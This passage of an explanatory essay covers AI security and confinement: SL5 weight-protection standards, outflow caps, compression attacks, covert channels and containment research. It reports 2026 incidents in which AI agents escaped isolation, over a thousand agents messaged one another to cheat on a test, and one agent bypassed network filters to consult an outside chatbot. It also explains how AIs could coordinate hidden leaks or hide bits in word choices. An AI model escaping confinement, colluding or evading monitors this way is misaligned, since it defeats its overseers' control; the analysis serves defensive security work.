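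The most detailed work built on the report concerns its top level, SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a group set up there that is writing a technical standard and a plan for reaching SL5. The SL5 Task Force (2026) dated the first version March and updated it in June. It wants AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) acknowledges that private companies may be unable to meet some of the requirements without government help.

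The standard is much more specific than the five definitions:

- **Isolation.** The weights stay in enclaves that contain as little software as possible, inside a network with no outside connections.
- **Outflow.** Hardware caps the data that leaves each enclave, so the cap holds even if every other defence fails or nobody notices the attack. If staff have to move more data between enclaves than the cap allows, they carry it on encrypted drives.
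- **Emanations.** The task force has not settled which TEMPEST zone the rooms should meet, how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

The unresolved question about emanations matters more for keys than for weights. At the 300,000 bits per second of the BitJabber radio channel, a key would leak in less than a millisecond. The weights of Mistral Large 4 would take almost 11 months, and somebody would have to keep a receiver within a few metres of the machine throughout.

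The section on outflow, *Prevent Exfiltration*, supplements a control in the same NIST catalogue that contains covert channel analysis. It doesn't give a figure for the cap either, so developers have to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the model's size and the attackers they expect.

Outsiders can't tell which security levels developers have reached. A director of the task force said in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that developers do not publish their levels. The director estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

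### Smaller files and partial thefts

An outflow limit protects weights only if they are much larger than everything the network legitimately sends out. A thief can narrow that gap by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could shrink them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, because the thief can spend time repairing the model afterwards.

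These ratios assume that each weight starts at two bytes. With the one byte assumed here, they fall to between 8 and 50, which would reduce Mistral Large 4 to between 131 and 21 gigabytes. Even the 21-gigabyte version would take 53 years to leave at 100 bits per second, but less than three minutes at a gigabit per second.

The upper end of the range is uncertain. Brown and colleagues tested repaired models only up to 7 billion weights. At about sevenfold compression, the largest of these dropped from 70.5 to 61.2 percent on a general knowledge test, although it had received much less repair training than a smaller model that lost almost nothing. Their most extreme ratios come from a 70-billion-weight model whose performance they did not fully evaluate. A cautious developer should still assume at least eightfold compression when setting a cap.

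Brown and colleagues assume that a fraction of a model is worth far less than the whole, whereas a spy could use each of the satellite images in the National Computer Security Center's example by itself. Adapters, which are private additions to a public model, are the exception, because a thief can download the public model and needs to steal only the adapter. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post about the compression research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that an adapter takes up 10 to 200 megabytes and that a team of about 20 AI researchers receives 0.7 gigabytes a day from its models. A cap of 0.7 gigabytes a day would let an adapter out in roughly 20 minutes to 7 hours.

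### What a busy service sends out

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need. A commenter on the same blog post puts the traffic through OpenAI's programming interface at 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. Most of these were probably input, which doesn't leave the network. If 10 percent were output, as the commenter guesses, and each token takes two bytes, the daily outflow was

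8.64 × 10¹² × 0.1 × 2 ≈ 1.7 terabytes.

That is as much data as the weights of Mistral Large 4 every 15 hours.

The post's own estimate for OpenAI is 1 terabyte a day, but it rests on a conversion error. The post converts a trillion tokens a day at another company, OpenRouter, to 500 gigabytes, when at two bytes each they would make 2 terabytes. Correcting this raises the OpenAI estimate to 4 terabytes. The post also assumes that half the tokens are output, and using the commenter's 10 percent instead lowers the corrected estimate to 0.8 terabytes. The original figure is therefore still the right order of magnitude, though traffic has probably grown since.

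Spreading the service over several data centres helps if the attacker has broken into only one. With ten sites and a separate cap at each, a single site would need about six days to send out as much data as the weights contain. If the attacker controls all ten, each can send a different tenth of the weights, and spreading the service no longer helps.

A thief can't use the whole allowance without being noticed, because customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving. But some of it is spare, because a cap has to leave room for busy periods. If the cap is 20 percent above an average of 1.7 terabytes a day, a thief using only the spare capacity could send out the uncompressed weights in about three days, or in about nine hours with eightfold compression.

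The SL5 standard caps outflow on the assumption that the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave. That is usually untrue for a popular public service, and the standard calls for other controls in such cases.

Slowing a theft also does little to stop it unless somebody is likely to notice it in the meantime. Brown and colleagues assume, for illustration, a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. A theft that takes ten days then has a 99 percent chance of success, and one that takes 1,000 days still has 37 percent. Delay also helps in a way this calculation leaves out, because the stolen model may not be worth much after several years.

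### Output budgets

If the outputs are too large for a tight cap, the developer can make them smaller. An output budget limits the number of bits that may leave, and the service must fit its answers within that limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, including two researchers at Anthropic, tested several ways to do this.

The simplest method is to compress the text inside the protected network and restore it outside. Language models are good at predicting the next token, so if both sides have the same small model, likely tokens need very few bits. This reduced real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size, or 9 percent with adapters trained on particular topics. When the large model was asked to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression, solutions to mathematics problems shrank to about 4 percent.

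The most extreme method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected network drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. A copy of the small model inside the network can generate the same questions for the large model there, so only the large model's ten one-bit answers have to leave, instead of a response of several thousand bits or more.

The next table applies these ratios to a service that would otherwise send out 1 terabyte a day. It shows how long a thief would need to send out the weights of Mistral Large 4 if they could use the entire budget.

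| How answers leave | Budget per day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 1 TB | 25 hours | 3 hours |
| Compressed | 180 GB | 6 days | 17 hours |
| Compressed with topic adapters | 90 GB | 12 days | 1.5 days |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 39 GB | 27 days | 3.4 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 4 GB | 260 days | 33 days |

Both sides can use compression, and the thief's eightfold compression cancels most of what the developer gains from the first two methods. Only the method in the last row gives defenders a month or more against compressed weights, and it is the least practical. On the harder tests, the ten answers corrected only 7 to 38 percent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large model had got right. The large model had also seen the correct solutions before it answered. On several tests, the small model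 improved almost as much when it answered its own questions, and on one set of competition mathematics it improved more. Much of the benefit therefore came from the small model checking its own work rather than from the ten bits.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking the answers for hidden data without changing them. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

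Budgets are more promising for a model that only a developer's own staff use. The SL5 standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, sending out summaries in place of full results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. To make the theft of Mistral Large 4 take two years, even at eightfold compression, the cap would have to be

1.05 × 10¹² / (2 × 31.6 million) ≈ 17,000 bits per second,

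or about 180 megabytes a day. This is 170 times the rate above which the Orange Book called a channel high. The team of 20 researchers would fit within it if their 0.7 gigabytes a day compressed as well as the chatbot conversations did, to about 63 megabytes. A company with 2,000 such users would need 6.3 gigabytes a day, and the compressed weights could leave in three weeks.

### Secrets that fit through any limit

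Under a cap of 17,000 bits per second, the 20-page description of a training method could leak in 19 seconds. Such a document may be very valuable to a competitor that has the computers to train its own model. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard focuses on weights, and the company protects its other intellectual property through its wider security programme.

Checking the answers doesn't stop short secrets from leaking either. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues reduce what a thief can hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, but 0.5 percent of 1,000 gigabytes a day is 5 gigabytes, enough for more than 150 million keys. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a more sensitive way of combining evidence from many answers, but some slow leaks still escaped detection. They conclude that such rates could slow the theft of weights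 sufficiently but "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets".

Some short secrets also protect the weights. Under the SL5 standard, staff may carry weights between enclaves on encrypted drives. Anyone who copies such a drive already has the terabyte of encrypted weights and needs only the key, which could leak in four minutes at 1 bit per second. An attacker could therefore get the model even if the outflow limit works as intended. The developer has to keep track of every drive and protect the key by other means, such as a cryptographic module that uses the key without releasing it. Replacing a leaked key protects later transfers, but the old key still unlocks any copies already made.

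## Which assumptions of the old grades hold for an AI program

A cap on outflow works the same way whatever is leaking the data. The other grades depend more on who is leaking what to whom. Engineers in classified computing assumed that a spy had planted a Trojan horse, that an accomplice was waiting for its signals in a prearranged code, and that the secrets carried labels. They also assumed that an analyst could list everything programs shared, and that the permitted outputs were narrow. An advanced AI program fits some of these assumptions much better than others.

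### Early proposals

The philosopher David Chalmers raised the problem of "leakproofing" the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI systems improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, treated this as a case of Lampson's confinement problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from the AI while people benefited from it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely. As an example of a covert channel, he described an AI that sends Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan.

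Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, were concerned with testing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most mental tasks. They expected careful developers to test such a system thoroughly before using it, which requires a container that holds during the tests. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) divided containers into three kinds:

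- **Heavy containment** uses only measures that developers have strong theoretical reasons to trust, even against a superintelligent AI. Examples are running the AI as an encrypted computation or limiting its output to a few yes-or-no answers.
- **Medium containment** may raise costs, but not by an order of magnitude. Examples are special hardware and preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
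- **Light containment** uses convenient, existing tools such as firewalls and virtual machines.

Work on containing AI predicted that developers in a competitive race would reject heavy containment because they would fall behind. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of this work, considered the language for describing containment too underdeveloped for practical use.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Yampolskiy focused on restricting a single AI and did not ask what happens when the sender and receiver can both reason about what to communicate.

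### A sender that nobody planted

A Trojan horse does what its author wrote, so an examiner who reads the code can in principle find the secret function. Van Vleck's plan to certify every program relied on this. An AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone wrote line by line, and as Schroeder de Witt points out, there is generally no complete specification to check it against. An examiner may be able to certify a program that an AI agent has written, but that certifies only part of the agent.

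Some of the old methods apply equally well to an AI program. Capacity accounts for codes that nobody has thought of yet, and the seL4 proof holds even if every program is malicious. Measurements based on one particular attack, such as the developers' figure for fuzzy time, are less reliable, because an AI program that tried thousands of variations might find a better attack.

Attack potential is harder to apply because its categories, from layman to a team of experts, describe people. The cache attack on Linux's disk encryption scored 14 points: 7 for two months of work, 6 for an expert and 1 for access. If an AI program already running on the machine found the attack within a day, only the 6 points for expertise would remain. A total of 6 is rated Basic, so the product would fail at every level. An evaluator would also have to decide whether expertise is still worth 6 points when anyone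 can copy the program that provides it.

Recent evidence suggests the search can be short. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems while it paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on 1 October. If the whole search took place during the pause, it would score at most 2 points for time.

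### A code without a meeting

The sender and receiver in the old examples agree on a code beforehand. Schroeder de Witt argues that two capable AI programs may not need to do this, because they know many of the same things about the world and can expect each other to find the same facts important. Game theorists use the term Schelling point for a choice that each side expects the other to make. For example, two people who have to meet in New York but cannot contact each other might both go to Grand Central Station.

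His argument builds on Lampson's billing example, in which a service holds a customer's financial records and sends its owner a bill that the customer can check only roughly. Suppose the service and the owner's program can each work out that the most damaging fact in the records is whether the customer will default on her debts. The bill then only has to carry a yes or a no, because the service doesn't have to use any of the channel's capacity to explain which fact it is sending.

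A limit on leakage is therefore not necessarily a limit on harm. Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, at least one of which has to be true before an engineer can infer the second from the first:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to send.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The channel can carry less information than the most damaging fact contains.

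The third condition is easy to meet for model weights, where the harm is spread over trillions of bits, but very hard to meet for a single fact. By the entropy formula, the answer to whether someone has a disease that affects one person in a hundred contains about 0.08 bit of information. A channel at the Orange Book's lowest mark, 0.1 bit per second, can carry that in less than a second. Even a channel limited to 0.04 bit in total could remove half of the receiver's uncertainty on average. Schroeder de Witt's stricter wording elsewhere, that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact, is therefore the safer test.

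The argument has a gap, because agreeing on which fact matters does not settle how the bill expresses it. If the service uses an odd number of cents for "yes" and the owner's program reads it as "no", the owner learns the opposite of the truth. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary evidence that agents' ability to coordinate depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. Two copies of the same model are a more worrying case, because each can predict the other's choice from what it would do itself. The receiver might even be a later run of the same program, if anything survives from the earlier one, so Lampson's requirement that a confined program have no memory still makes sense.

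Schroeder de Witt also exaggerates the contrast with older software when he writes that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record. A spy who writes a Trojan horse can tell it to look for the credit score, and the National Computer Security Center assumed in its session key example that an attacker would go straight for the 64 bits that mattered. The advantage of an AI program is that it can choose what to leak after seeing the data, so nobody outside has to know in advance what the files contain.

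### Secrets without labels

Labels still work for identifiable pieces of data, such as model weights, encryption keys and customers' records, but they work badly for what a model has learned. If a developer trained a model on a million public documents and one Top Secret report, ADEPT-50's high water mark rule would make every answer Top Secret, even those unrelated to the report. Someone would have to declassify the answers one by one, or people would start ignoring the labels.

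With an AI, developers may also want to keep information from the program itself. Babcock and colleagues listed kinds of information that could help an AI escape, including personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the software and hardware it runs on. A cleverer system might learn about people from novels, or about its surroundings from physics texts. Nobody knew how much to withhold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much of how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, had argued that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation.

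Babcock and colleagues thought that hiding information from a confined system was feasible, since researchers control everything it learns from. They acknowledged that this conflicts with another aim of safety research, teaching an AI what people value, because the same knowledge helps it manipulate them. Developers have not limited their systems' knowledge this strictly. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, one of OpenAI's agents in training could search a stored copy of the web.

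### Too many shared resources to list

The seL4 proof accounts for every storage channel, but only in a very small kernel that runs on a single processor core. An advanced AI needs many connected computers, as well as graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and require low-level access to the hardware. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that existing isolation tools were not designed with such clusters in mind, and said they were not sure how to deal with the drivers.

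OpenAI's tests suggest the problem has grown since then. The company said its agents escaped from their restricted environments and "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries", according to The Tribune. The agents exploited flaws in open-source components and mistakes in how the company had set up its services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

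In the Orange Book's terms, all this software was part of the trusted computing base, because the isolation depended on it. The 1972 Air Force study had required such software to be small enough to analyse completely, but this software was too large. A designer can still meet that requirement by putting the AI in an enclave with very little software, as the SL5 standard proposes for model weights. Each tool the AI is then allowed to use, such as a search engine or a package installer, adds to the list of shared resources.

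### Answers as a legitimate channel

An AI's answer is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill for using a program. A customer can mask the bill by calculating the amount, but could mask the answer only by writing it first, which would make the AI unnecessary.

The rule can be relaxed for questions with a single correct answer that a trusted program can check. Suppose a customer asks for the prime factors of a large number in ascending order. Finding them may be extremely hard, but the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that each one is prime. If the checker discards everything except the correct answer, the AI can choose only whether to give that answer or withhold it, so each question leaks at most one bit, apart from timing.

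Most useful answers leave much more choice. If the customer in the bill example accepts any total within a 100-dollar range, the service can choose among 10,000 amounts, enough to encode about 13 bits. If every tenth word of a 500-word answer could be either of two equally good synonyms, the answer could hide 50 bits, and six such answers could carry a 256-bit key. Babcock and colleagues suggested adding noise to outputs to remove hidden messages. Having trusted software reword the answer would destroy a code based on synonyms, but not a message in the content, such as which of two equally good suppliers the AI recommends.

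The remaining option is to reduce the number of bits. Yampolskiy proposed asking a few yes-or-no questions and securely shuffling the answers before anyone sees them. In slides on containment, Babcock called a small number of multiple-choice questions the "strictest possible policy", because a few bits leave "no room to hide messages or tricks". He was largely right about tricks, since three bits are too few to hold a persuasive argument. But Schroeder de Witt's argument shows that a few bits can still carry a message if the secret is a yes or a no.

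An answer chosen from eight options can leak 3 bits, so 86 such answers are enough to leak a 256-bit key. The limit therefore has to apply to the AI's total output while the secret is still valuable, not to each answer. This limit also makes the AI much less useful, as the experiments with ten yes-or-no answers showed.

If people need full sentences from the AI, a developer can still limit who reads them. Babcock's slides rate publishing an output as much riskier than showing it to the developers, and rate information as safer the less directly the AI controls it. These rules may reduce the harm, but they don't limit the number of bits the AI can send.

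### Influence in the other direction

The old grades mostly measure how secrets get out, but covert channels can also threaten integrity by letting untrusted influence in. The Trojan horse in the cheque-printing program needed a covert channel to receive an outsider's instructions because the policy did not let it take them openly.

An AI agent that reads web pages or email routinely takes in untrusted text, so anyone who can write to those pages or send it a message can try to influence it without a covert channel. Engineers gain little from searching for covert channels into the agent until they have controlled these open inputs.

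Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an air gap, which disconnects a laboratory from the internet, does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from the AI inside.

The AI's answers also influence whoever reads them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examines confined systems that can only answer questions. It describes them as safer than AIs that can act freely, but not particularly safe, because people can fall into traps, be manipulated or become dependent on the system. A channel's capacity does not indicate how serious this kind of harm could be, since a false "yes" to the question of whether a reactor design is safe contains at most one bit.

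An AI model's output can also compromise the software that reads it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new isolation requirement covers software exposed to this risk. An analyst following the Orange Book's approach would ask how many bits the output could leak, but this risk depends more on what the receiving program does with those bits.

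### Covert channels or ordinary openings?

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research organisation METR. Business Standard reported that another OpenAI agent got past the company's network filtering on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions.

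Under the National Computer Security Center's definition, both the July and September cases might count as covert channels because the rules forbade the communication. The July case does not fit Lampson's definition because, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents communicated through a shared service whose designers had not explicitly tried to keep its users apart. This is closer to leaving a message in a shared file than to signalling through a disk quota. The September case is less clear. The agent used a network service for something other than its normal purpose, but OpenAI attributed the failure to a gap in its network restrictions.

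In practice, both routes were ordinary security holes. The agents could exchange readable text through them without measuring delays or overcoming noise, and engineers could close them with normal security controls. Under the Center's test for telling channels from bugs, both were unjustifiable because there was no good reason to keep them.

Both failures also affected integrity. The July agents shared ways to cheat on a test they were supposed to take separately, and the September agent obtained outside help. A limit on outgoing data designed to protect model weights probably wouldn't have stopped either one. The July messages passed between agents inside OpenAI's systems, and the September agent could have sent a few short questions under almost any limit.

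Monitoring did not make up for the openings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged an improvised message board on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation. In September, the run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In that time, even a channel at the Orange Book's acceptable rate of 1 bit per second could leak 9,000 bits, or 35 encryption keys.

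This supports the view that exotic channels are a distraction. Babcock and colleagues mentioned speculation about AIs that turn ordinary hardware into radios, but they considered common software flaws "a more pressing concern". Every major isolation product they examined had had critical flaws in the previous two years. For similar reasons, the National Computer Security Center in 1993 left out channels that only administrators could exploit through privileged software, because administrators usually have more effective ways to leak data. An AI agent with administrator rights has them too. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident likewise begins its plan of action with network and access protections.

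The opposing view is that covert channels become decisive once the easier routes are gone, just as an attacker inside an air-gapped network might turn to radio if nobody could bring in USB drives. Schroeder de Witt adds that more capable AI will help the sender more than the defender. Defenders will get better at monitoring and at reducing the channels' capacity, but neither reliably limits the harm if one well-chosen bit is enough to cause it.

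His argument is convincing for the channels that remain after everything else is closed, but less so for ordinary openings. OpenAI used AI agents to find flaws and then fixed them, which directly helps the defender. It is uncertain how much this helps, because METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in October and, according to The Straits Times, had not verified the company's fixes.

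Turchin (2021) offers a way to combine the two views. He considers confinement a poor solution by itself but a useful additional measure, and proposes several levels of defence modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants.

On the evidence of 2026, developers should close the ordinary openings first. None of these accounts clearly describes an AI that signalled through a cache, a disk quota or a cooling fan, although OpenAI's phrase about isolation boundaries leaves the possibility open. But some decisions about covert channels can't wait, because new processors or a different division of hardware may take years, while engineers can correct a firewall rule quickly. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017 for starting early on any improvement that needs more than bug fixes. A developer building a data centre for future models therefore has to decide now which programs will share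 processors and which keys will be stored on the same machines.
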